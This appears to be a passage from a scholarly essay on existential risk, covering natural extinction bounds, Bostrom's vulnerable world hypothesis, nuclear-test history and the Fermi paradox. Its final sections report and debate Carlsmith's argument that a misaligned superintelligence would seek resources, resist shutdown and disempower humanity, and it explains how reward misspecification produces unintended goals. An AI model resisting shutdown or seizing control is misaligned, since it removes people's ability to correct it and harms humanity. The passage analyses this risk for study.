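To cause human extinction, a disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill nearly all of them, or leave them infertile. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to do this by itself. Disease contributed to 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, and he thinks it could help wipe out a human population already weakened by another disaster.

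A strain of a natural pathogen that kills its hosts quickly tends to infect fewer people, because most infections pass between people who are well enough to meet others. Natural selection therefore often favours milder strains, but there are exceptions. HIV can be deadly because it spreads for years before it kills. Plague lives in rodents and travels on fleas, so it can persist even if it kills most of the people it infects.

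Immunity also limits pandemics. Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease physician at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that an infection could kill many people but that some would be resilient and survive. Survivors are often immune afterwards, so fewer people can catch the disease and each case leads to fewer new ones. An epidemic can therefore die out well before it reaches everyone.

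Some groups also avoid infection. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa quarantined arriving ships, and the territory recorded no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. Even a disease that killed everyone it infected could wipe out humanity only if it reached every remote island, research station and submarine before the people there cut themselves off.

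An engineered pathogen might escape some of these limits. Unlike a natural pathogen, it would not have to descend from ancestors that all spread successfully, so it could combine traits that evolution would rarely produce together. It would evolve once it was spreading and might become milder, though perhaps not soon enough. Isolation would also work less well if nobody knew there was an epidemic. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "stealth" scenario, from work by Gopal and colleagues, in which an infection reaches most of humanity before it causes symptoms.

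Immunity might fail too. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. They feared that the immune systems of humans, animals and plants would not recognise such bacteria, and that natural predators would not control their numbers. If they are right, a disease could attack people and their food supply at the same time. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and even engineered pathogens might leave some people alive. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who have studied the risk, call extinction from a bioweapon extremely unlikely but do not rule it out. The history of natural disease is weaker evidence about engineered pathogens, because it contains none.

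### The bound on natural extinction risk

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out how much Bostrom's argument from humanity's long survival can prove. They looked for the highest natural background risk (the yearly chance of human extinction from causes humans did not create) that is consistent with how long humanity has survived. This approach has the advantage of covering dangers nobody has discovered yet.

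If the risk is the same every year, and *p* stands for that risk, then

chance of surviving 200,000 years = (1 − *p*)^200,000

With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had about a 10% chance of lasting this long. With a risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. The 200,000 years come from human fossils found in Ethiopia. Older fossils from Morocco, or the origin of the genus *Homo*, give a longer period and so a lower limit:

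| Starting point | Years survived | Risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving | Risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Each percentage is the chance of surviving if the risk has a given value, not the chance that the risk has that value. An event with a 10% chance is not very surprising, so the third column gives only moderate confidence that the risk is lower, while the last column gives near certainty. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 1 in 870 over a century, and the true figure is probably lower.

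The row for *Homo* needs more caution than the other two, because a genus can survive while species within it die out. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000, and both are extinct. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their limits with the extinction rates of other mammals. The highest estimate they cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or an annual risk of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. That is well within the limits based on *Homo sapiens* but slightly above the 1 in 870,000 based on the genus.

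The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller. It suits asteroids well, since the chance of an impact does not depend on what people do. It suits pandemics less well, because early humans lived in small, scattered groups and a disease can now cross the world in a day. Even so, for natural disease to have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have made it at least 14 times more dangerous, and perhaps 870 times. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, adds that modern civilisation is fragile in ways that earlier societies were not, so a natural disaster might do more harm now.

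The calculation also covers only extinction. A natural disaster that permanently ended civilisation but left some people alive would also be a threshold event. Human survival over those 200,000 years is little evidence of how likely such a disaster is, because for most of that time humans were hunter-gatherers with no advanced civilisation to destroy.

### The survivor objection

People can make this calculation only if their species has survived. Suppose that a species like humans arose on each of a thousand planets, and that natural disasters soon killed off all but one. Scientists of the surviving species would look back on a long and safe history and might conclude that such disasters were rare. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that observers tend to underestimate the danger for this reason. It uses the example of Chicxulub, where a smaller impact might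 have left the dinosaurs in place and a much larger one might have killed the ancestors of humans too. Only an impact within a narrow range of sizes could have led to people who study the crater. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom later named this effect the "anthropic shadow".

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because only survivors can study their past, would hide a high extinction risk only under unusual conditions. Suppose species like ours typically lasted a thousand years but usually needed a million to develop science. Very few would develop it before dying out, and nearly all of those would have done so within about a thousand years, so their scientists would look back on a short history. Because humans have a long history, a high extinction risk is a poor explanation of what we observe, even after allowing for this bias.

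The paper tests this with several models of how long it takes a species to become capable of studying its own past. If the ability can appear by chance in any year, the correction is at most a factor of two, however rare the ability is. The largest correction changes the 1 in 87,000 limit to about 1 in 53,000 and the 1 in 14,000 limit to about 1 in 12,000. If instead every species needs almost exactly 200,000 years to develop science, every species that can ask the question has survived at least that long, so it can't infer anything about the risk from its own survival.

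Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find the fixed schedule implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. If the timing could differ that much within one species, science could probably have come much earlier too. This is fairly good evidence against a fixed schedule, but it does not show that science could have appeared in the first few thousand years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rely on the weaker claim that the chance of an early start was greater than one in hundreds of millions, which is hard to dispute.

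*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* applies similar reasoning to disasters that would destroy whole planets. If these were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could reach them. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are rare. More recently, the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas has argued that the supposed bias does not exist. An older thought experiment by John Leslie shows why someone might think so. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen could not have observed his own death, but he is still right to suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, humanity's survival can be evidence that the risk is low, even though nobody could have observed humanity's extinction.

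Evidence that does not depend on human survival avoids most of the dispute. Astronomers can count the asteroids near the Earth and the craters on the Moon, and neither count would be different if a past impact had nearly wiped out humanity's ancestors. There is less evidence of this kind for volcanoes. One estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen about every 17,000 years, which would be alarming if each had a good chance of killing everyone. The largest of the past two million years, at Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, apparently did not come close to doing so. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most other great apes show no sign of a population collapse at the time.

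## Whether an invention can be a threshold event

Humanity's long survival limits how high the natural risk of extinction can be, but it is poor evidence about inventions, because the most powerful ones are less than a century old. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom leaves open whether people will one day invent something that destroys civilisation by default, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that they won't.

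Bostrom returns to the urn that Urban described, with balls instead of marbles. Inventions that do moderate harm or bring mixed results are now grey instead of red, and a black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can draw balls but can't put them back, because nobody can un-invent anything. He thinks humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, and he credits luck rather than wise policy.

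### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point have capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features, all of which Bostrom finds in the world today:

1. States can't watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing things that are illegal and that almost everyone condemns.
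2. No reliable mechanism gets states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People's motives vary widely. Many people and governments want money, power or comfort, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That death toll would be more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza, as a share of population. It is still far too low for a threshold event, since Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a larger share of its people. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if every black ball in the urn caused only a global catastrophe. Bostrom also describes a stricter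 version, in which some level of technology leads by default to an existential catastrophe. The pessimistic half of the tripwire claim depends on this version, but he sets it aside because he wants to know when drastic precautions would be justified, and a lesser disaster could justify them.

The hypothesis doesn't imply that civilisation is doomed, because people might leave the semi-anarchic condition in time. Bostrom thinks that extremely effective policing and strong global governance would together protect the world from most black balls. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that software monitors around the clock. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

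Bostrom does not say whether such a system would be desirable overall, and he admits that a world government with a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. A permanent world tyranny meets all four conditions for a threshold event, so the system could cause the kind of event it was meant to prevent. Giving up invention would not avoid catastrophe either, since Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that some possible inventions would destroy civilization by default but denies that state surveillance would help.

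### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom's best-known example, "easy nukes", starts from a real event in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was annoyed, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

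Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but enough of the materials would have remained. Bostrom assumes that, among billions of people, several hundred would each destroy a city, whether from hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. He doesn't assume that any one person could destroy civilisation. The harder a weapon is to make, the more damage each use must do for the world to be vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but civilisation probably would not if the same effort produced an engineered pathogen that could kill billions.

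An easily made bomb is less absurd than it may seem, because the energy is not the hard part. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that electricity equal to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000. Nuclear weapons are expensive mainly because of the materials and engineering, which nobody could have known before studying the physics.

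Easy nukes would also make recovery difficult. In Bostrom's grimmer scenario, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb any more. If the survivors' descendants ever rebuilt, they would again have glass and batteries, and would either remember how to make the bomb or rediscover it. Unlike a collapse caused by an asteroid, this one might well be permanent, because each recovery would bring back the cause of the disaster.

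In "safe first strike", only a few powerful states can do the damage, but they have strong reasons to do it. During the Cold War, both superpowers kept missiles on submarines that the other side could not reliably find, so neither could expect to attack without being destroyed in return. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Each side would have feared an imminent attack and could have saved itself only by striking first. He puts a race to build superintelligence in the same category. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival who would take even greater risks.

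In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, billions of people each do something slightly harmful because it benefits them, as they do now when they burn fossil fuels. He imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, so that the temperature rises by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C. Such warming might be bad enough to be a threshold event, but it would fail the condition of date if it built up over several generations.

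Finally, a technology might carry a danger that nobody has noticed. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment starts a process that turns ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the Earth. Physicists who have studied this possibility put the chance at practically zero, though Bostrom thinks they are far more likely to have made an undetected mistake than to be right but unlucky. He reserves this category for cases in which even people who cooperated fully would have gone ahead, because they believed the benefits outweighed the risk.

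### The atmosphere and the lithium

Physicists had to consider a danger of this sort before they tested the first atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American Manhattan Project, realised that the bomb would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history. At such temperatures light atomic nuclei can fuse and release energy. If nitrogen nuclei in the air did this fast enough, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the bomb's design, informed his superior and ordered more calculations. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller also took his concern to Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division.

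The reaction could spread only if each newly heated region of air gained more energy from fusion than it lost. Most of the loss comes from electrons in the hot air, which radiate their energy. Because air is transparent, that radiation escapes instead of heating the air nearby. Three of the project's scientists set out the argument in a 1946 report, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. They deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety margin shrank as the temperature rose, but only bombs far larger than any they were considering could have made it narrow. At that size, a further loss to radiation would have stopped the reaction.

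They still called for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. By then the Trinity test of July 1945 had shown that one bomb could explode without igniting the air. In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory ruled out the danger for both air and sea. Even if the oceans held twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

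If the physics had been different, the Trinity test would have met all four conditions for a threshold event, since it would have killed everyone almost immediately and for good. An invention could therefore be a threshold event in principle. Trinity also shows that people can sometimes check whether an invention would be catastrophic before they try it, although how far they can trust such a check is a separate question.

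Bostrom doubts it because of a later test. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear device, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. He reports that scientists had expected a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the forecast at 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts it at 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) calls it the largest nuclear test in American history.

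The scientists had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would add to the explosion, but lithium-7 contributed even more. Fallout spread over about 18,000 square kilometres and reached nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists made their mistake in this calculation and not in the earlier one about the atmosphere.

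Castle Bravo shows that expert nuclear physicists can overlook an important reaction, and pessimistic assumptions protect only against dangers that someone has thought of. But the yield forecast was a best estimate, and best estimates are sometimes wrong. The scientists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere were trying to rule that out, and they left a margin for error. The Castle Bravo mistake is a reason to trust such calculations less, but not to think that the world nearly ended in 1945.

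Bostrom also imagines that the physicists had found a 1% chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the matter. They would have wanted to wait, but feared that Germany might not. He thinks they might have decided to go ahead. In that case competition would have been as much a cause as bad luck, so he regards the example as close to "safe first strike".

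### Whether 1945 was a threshold event

The arrival of nuclear weapons in 1945 meets some of the conditions for a threshold event, although they did not destroy the civilisation that invented them and Bostrom counts them as a grey ball. Their arrival happened within weeks, it put people in every country at risk, and nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build the bomb. The remaining question is whether it permanently made humanity's prospects much worse.

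That depends on how long the danger lasts. As an invented example, suppose that nuclear weapons bring a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a war from which humanity never recovers. The chance of at least one such war is then

1 − 0.999^*n*

after *n* years, which is about 10% after a century and 63% after a thousand years. If nothing could ever end the danger, such a war would be almost certain eventually. Cotton-Barratt and Ord date a permanent tyranny's catastrophe to the takeover, because after that humanity's destruction is only a matter of time, and by the same reasoning 1945 would be a threshold event. But if people removed the danger within a century, they would have lost only about a tenth of the future's expected value, far below the 50% or 90% that Greaves suggests for an existential catastrophe.

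In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability that opens with an invention can be temporary or permanent. It can close when people find an affordable defence or lose the ability to make the weapon. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable for good, though he thinks people could still prevent a disaster by changing how they govern themselves. He considers nuclear weapons a possible permanent vulnerability because an adequate defence may not exist.

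The history of nuclear weapons supports more than one view of how dangerous they are. The superpowers had about 70,000 warheads between them in 1986, yet no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and only nine states have them. President Kennedy later thought the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war had been between one in three and one in two. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on past near misses, that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the risk was always very low. Most of these judgements are about the chance of any nuclear war, but only a war from which humanity could not recover would be a threshold event.

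On balance, 1945 looks like the start of a standing danger rather than a threshold event. People can still disarm, and a free and prosperous future remains reasonably likely. The invention made a new kind of threshold event possible, but it would take a war to bring one about. Urban's tripwire, by contrast, sets off the upheaval as soon as someone reaches it.

### Inventions as black balls for other peoples

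Bostrom knows of no civilisation that its own inventions destroyed rather than transformed. He mentions Easter Island, where, in Jared Diamond's account, the people cut down their forests and then suffered a collapse. Other researchers dispute that account, which in any case concerns a single island. But inventions have destroyed civilisations that did not make them. Bostrom writes that the ships and weapons with which Europeans crossed the oceans could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. He also thinks that better technology probably helped *Homo sapiens* drive the Neanderthals and Denisovans to extinction.

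These cases don't fit his definition, since a black ball destroys the civilisation that draws it. They also weren't threshold events for the whole species, and neither were the epidemics that caused most of the deaths in the Americas. But the victims could not have foreseen what was coming from anything in their own technology.

The same cases suggest that a society can be harmed by dangerous inventions even if it avoids making them. The Tasmanians had no say in whether Europeans built ocean-going ships. Today an invention can affect every country within days, so if one group draws a black ball from the urn, the rest of humanity may be in the Tasmanians' position.

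### The argument from the silent sky

Human history can't show how often inventions destroy the species that make them, because it covers only one such species, which has survived. Other civilisations, if they exist, might provide more cases. The galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun, but astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is said to have asked where everybody was.

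The economist Robin Hanson argued in his 1998 essay *The Great Filter* that something must stop nearly all lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads through space, so at least one step on the way must be extremely hard. The steps he listed include the origin of life, complex cells, large animals that use tools, and finally expansion to other stars. Humanity is already past the hard step if it is the origin of life. But if all the steps so far were easy, the hard one lies ahead, and most civilisations at humanity's stage fail. On this argument, finding simple life that had arisen independently on Mars would be bad news, because it would suggest that the origin of life is not the hard step.

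In 2024 the astronomer Michael Garrett proposed that AI is the filter. He suggested that civilisations tend to develop superintelligence before they have settled other planets, when a single disaster can still destroy them, and that they typically last less than 200 years after becoming technological. This would explain the silence, because the average number of civilisations in existence at one time equals the rate at which they arise multiplied by how long they last. If the galaxy produced one every century and each lasted 200 years, there would usually be only two, compared with 10,000 if each lasted a million years.

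One difficulty with Garrett's proposal is that a superintelligence might survive its makers. Urban's Turry kills everyone partly because she can use their atoms, and a machine with such a goal would have the same reason to take over other planets and stars. Hanson's filter has to stop machines from spreading as well as the creatures who built them. If misaligned superintelligences often arose and expanded, astronomers might expect to see traces of them, such as stars dimmed by huge energy collectors. The absence of such traces would then be evidence against the proposal.

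Garrett's defenders can reply that a superintelligence might destroy itself along with its makers, or have a goal that doesn't require it to expand. His calculation may need only that the superintelligence sends no detectable signals. Machines that expanded at nearly the speed of light would also be hard to see before they arrived, and observers could exist only in places the machines had not yet reached. But a filter has to work almost every time, and it is hard to see why nearly every superintelligence would end up destroyed or quiet.

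The lack of evidence for alien civilisations may need no explanation. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that the puzzle comes from treating guesses as known values. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying single best guesses for several factors, such as the share of planets on which life begins.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simple example in which the chance of a civilisation at any one star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor has its average value of 0.1, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about a hundred civilisations, and an empty one would be almost impossible. But if one draws each factor at random from its range, more than a fifth of the simulated galaxies are empty. The average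 is still a hundred because a few galaxies have enormous numbers of civilisations.

The real uncertainty is much greater, because nobody knows how life began, and plausible estimates of how often it begins differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. When Sandberg and his colleagues used such ranges in the calculation, they found a 53% to 99.6% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy, and a 39% to 85% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. The higher figures take into account that we haven't found anyone else.

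This is the stronger of the two objections to Garrett, because it removes his main reason for looking for a filter in the future. The silence is much better evidence that life or intelligence rarely begins than that civilisations rarely last. The objection doesn't show that humanity is safe, since a species could be alone in the galaxy and still destroy itself. Nielsen opens his notes with a similar caution from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in 1978 thought that despairing over the absence of visitors was premature.

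### Objections to the urn

Bostrom's urn metaphor suggests that inventors draw technologies blindly. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that technologies develop out of one another, through testing and improvement, so people could map which inventions lead to which and avoid developing the dangerous ones. Bostrom thinks giving up technology in general looks hopeless. Ćirković compares this to despairing of a broken car because it has tens of thousands of parts, when a good mechanic knows how groups of parts work together and can find the fault.

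Bostrom had already conceded some of this. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and that elastic bands might join them, so pulling on one drags out others. He also replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors who reach in for "gold and glory, and citations". Because inventions depend on one another, he wants people to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first.

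A map of possible catastrophic inventions would help with that, but people might also use it to find them. Bostrom warns that studying a risk can spread dangerous information, and Nielsen thinks early warnings about AI inspired several power-seeking people to start what became the leading AI companies. Experts can also be badly wrong about what is possible. Rutherford knew as much about the atomic nucleus as anyone, yet he called nuclear energy moonshine just before Szilard's discovery. Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert and chief of staff of the American armed forces, said that the atomic bomb would never go off.

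A second objection is that a ball has no fixed colour, because an invention that would destroy one society might do little harm in another. Nielsen points out that fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines, building rules and materials that don't burn easily. Whether a new germ can cause a pandemic likewise depends on the immunity of the people exposed to it. He concludes that one has to judge whole sets of technologies, together with the laws and institutions around them.

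Nielsen calls the optimistic alternative the "friendly world hypothesis". This is roughly the idea that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation almost inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. For most of his life he assumed that something like it was true, but he thinks the science of the past hundred years is a good reason to doubt it.

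Nielsen treats the two hypotheses as positions on a continuum, and under Bostrom's definition of devastation both could be true. For example, future weapons might be almost certain to kill a billion or two people but very unlikely to end civilisation. Such a world would be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense and friendly in Nielsen's, and it would contain no tripwire for extinction. So arguing that technology will cause enormous disasters isn't enough to show that such a tripwire exists.

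The natural evidence for a friendly world is that people have invented a great deal and are still here. The strength of this evidence depends on how common black balls are and whether later draws resemble earlier ones. Suppose people have made 10,000 important inventions and one in 10,000 is a black ball. They would still have had a 37% chance of drawing none so far, and would have a 63% chance of drawing at least one in the next 10,000. Later inventions also tend to be more powerful, so having survived stone tools and steam engines is weak evidence that people will survive future inventions.

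The fact that nature has never produced an easy way to destroy the planet is also little reassurance. Nielsen argues that natural processes combine matter at random and in billions of years have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, while people who understand the science can search directly for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, each grain thinly coated with oxide. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they learned enough chemistry, one person with a little oxygen and a spark could set the whole surface alight. Nielsen admits that he has checked the chemistry only roughly, but he needs the example only to show that a world can look safe because its inhabitants don't understand it yet.

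Bostrom would probably accept that danger depends on the surrounding technology, but reply that protection may not come in time. He says in the article that some defences may be much harder to develop than the weapons they protect against, and that attack may keep the advantage even when technology has advanced as far as it can. Nuclear weapons are his best evidence, because more than eighty years after Hiroshima no country can reliably stop a large missile attack.

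## The argument that superintelligence would end human control of the future

A nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody uses it, and fallout does not resist the people who clean it up. A misaligned superintelligence might act without orders and work against anyone who tried to stop it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats this as the main difference between losing control of such a machine and an ordinary accident. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, an American funder. What he fears is disempowerment, the lasting loss of human control over what happens to humanity, with or without extinction. Writers put the argument for it in different ways, but most versions need five premises:

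1. Humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent and cooperate better.
2. A superintelligence would exceed humans in both respects.
3. It may have goals that its makers did not intend.
4. Most goals would give it a reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down.
5. Once it had acted on that reason, humans could not take control back.

If all five premises are true, building a superintelligence could disempower humanity. Premise 3 is worded with "may", so the argument identifies a danger but not how likely it is. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds plenty of opposition in the media but hardly any scholarly work that systematically develops the case against. The lack of a standard refutation is therefore only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

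### Gorillas, chimpanzees and mice

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the worry behind premise 1 the "gorilla problem". Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people decide. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that expecting humans to control a superintelligence determined to thwart them is like expecting gorillas to control humans.

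Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never had any say over the fate of mice. A single human without tools or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. For most of the past 300,000 years, people with brains much like ours lived as hunter-gatherers. They came to dominate other species only after many generations had accumulated shared knowledge and tools, so greater intelligence does not bring control by itself.

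That offers limited reassurance, because a superintelligence would not have to start from nothing. Developers already train AI systems on a large part of what humanity has written, and one system can run as many copies that share what they learn.

Carlsmith's other, stronger objection is that people choose how to build and train their machines, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. So although the gorilla comparison is decent evidence about what a far more capable species can do to a less capable one, it is no evidence about what goals a machine designed by humans would have.

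### What thinking can and cannot achieve

Some critics doubt that premise 2 makes sense. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) sort the ways humanity might survive powerful AI and discuss the objection that intelligence is not one quantity. Learning, reasoning, creativity and skill with language may not add up to a single score, in which case "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning.

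Carlsmith replies that houses also differ in many ways, but a mansion can still be better than a shack. The premise also doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. A machine that had exactly the thoughts a human has, but a trillion times faster, would be superintelligent in a plain enough sense. Cappelen and colleagues add that if millions of human-level AIs ran much of the economy and many weapons systems, a conflict with them could destroy humanity even though none of them was a superintelligence.

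The brain is certainly not the physical limit. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip runs about two billion cycles a second. But a chip cycle isn't equivalent to a thought, so the ratio doesn't measure how much faster a machine would think.

A harder objection is that people are rarely held back by a lack of intelligence. In a 2025 essay on AI and nuclear weapons that Rendall and colleagues discuss, the political scientist James Fearon points out that even the most brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production. He also argues that countries could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations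 adopt new methods slowly and have to test them where mistakes have serious consequences. They also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because more intelligence can't remove the uncertainty in such tasks.

The part about persuasion already looks less certain, given the finding that Hackenburg and colleagues state in the title of their 2026 preprint, "AI systems out-persuade expert humans". Persuading people to act against their own interests may still be harder.

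*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) gives an example of a physical limit. Suppose a machine becomes superintelligent within minutes and devises an unbeatable plan that needs seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox. The doses would still have to be made, which would give people time to stop the plan if they noticed it. Such limits mostly affect how quickly a superintelligence could gain power. They would protect humanity permanently only if it never obtained the factories and laboratories it needed, and companies and governments will have reasons to give it access to both.

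Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that people once found viruses hard to conceive of, yet biological weapons turned out to be a real danger. They are right that what is hard to imagine need not be improbable. But Fearon's question is a reason to doubt confident claims on either side. If nobody can say what a superintelligence could do, nobody can be sure that it could find hidden submarines or take over a government that was watching for it.

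### Whether biotechnology is the real danger

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, thinks the debate focuses on the wrong part of the machine. He distinguishes the "central system", which does the thinking, from the "peripheral systems" through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories and speech. He argues that an intelligence without peripheral systems can't hurt anyone, however brilliant or hostile it is. Great harm also doesn't require superintelligence. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs had no mind, and Stalin, who was not superintelligent, could kill about a million people in 1937 and 1938 because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus.

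Sotos ranks biotechnology high among the dangerous peripheral systems, because he thinks many people can already engineer a pathogen that could spread worldwide. On this view a superintelligence would merely be one more agent able to end civilisation. If *N* people have that ability, and each has a chance *P* of using it in a given year, then civilisation's median survival time in years is

ln 0.5 / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*))

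If 3,000 biologists could end civilisation and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year, the median time until one did would be 231 years. Adding a superintelligence no more dangerous than one biologist would shorten it by 28 days. With 30,000 such biologists, the median would be 23 years and the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours. The reduction is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of biologists, so one extra agent matters less when more people can already end civilisation.

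This result assumes that the machine is about as dangerous as one biologist, but Sotos also considers a machine with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, equivalent to about 50,000 of his biologists. In his formula, adding that machine to the original 3,000 people cuts the median from 231 years to about 13. Even in a world that already had 50,000 such people, adding the machine would cut the median from about 14 years to 7. Sotos thinks a world with that many such people is nearer and more likely than a machine that wants to kill everyone. He may be right, but his formula cannot support that forecast about biology and AI.

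His calculation also treats the machine as independent of everyone else. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the power a superintelligence confers matters most, whoever uses it. A superintelligence could help people with little training design a pathogen, which would raise *N*. Nielsen also thinks the focus on runaway machines has misled people, because those who find a machine takeover implausible tend to dismiss the other dangers too.

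Finally, Sotos measures the collapse of civilisation, which need not be permanent. People who survived an engineered plague could start to rebuild, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might try to stop them. It could also disempower people without using a weapon or causing any collapse. Sotos does make a good practical point that stricter control of laboratories would help against murderous humans now and a hostile machine later. Nobody has to settle the argument about superintelligence before tightening that control.

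### Where unintended goals would come from

Developers shape the goals of modern AI systems through training rather than programming them directly. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, they reward the behaviour they want and adjust the system to produce more of it. If they specify the goal badly, the danger Bengio described, the system can earn the reward without doing what they want. Even if the reward is accurate, the system may learn a different goal that happens to produce the same behaviour during training, and the developers would discover the difference only when circumstances changed.

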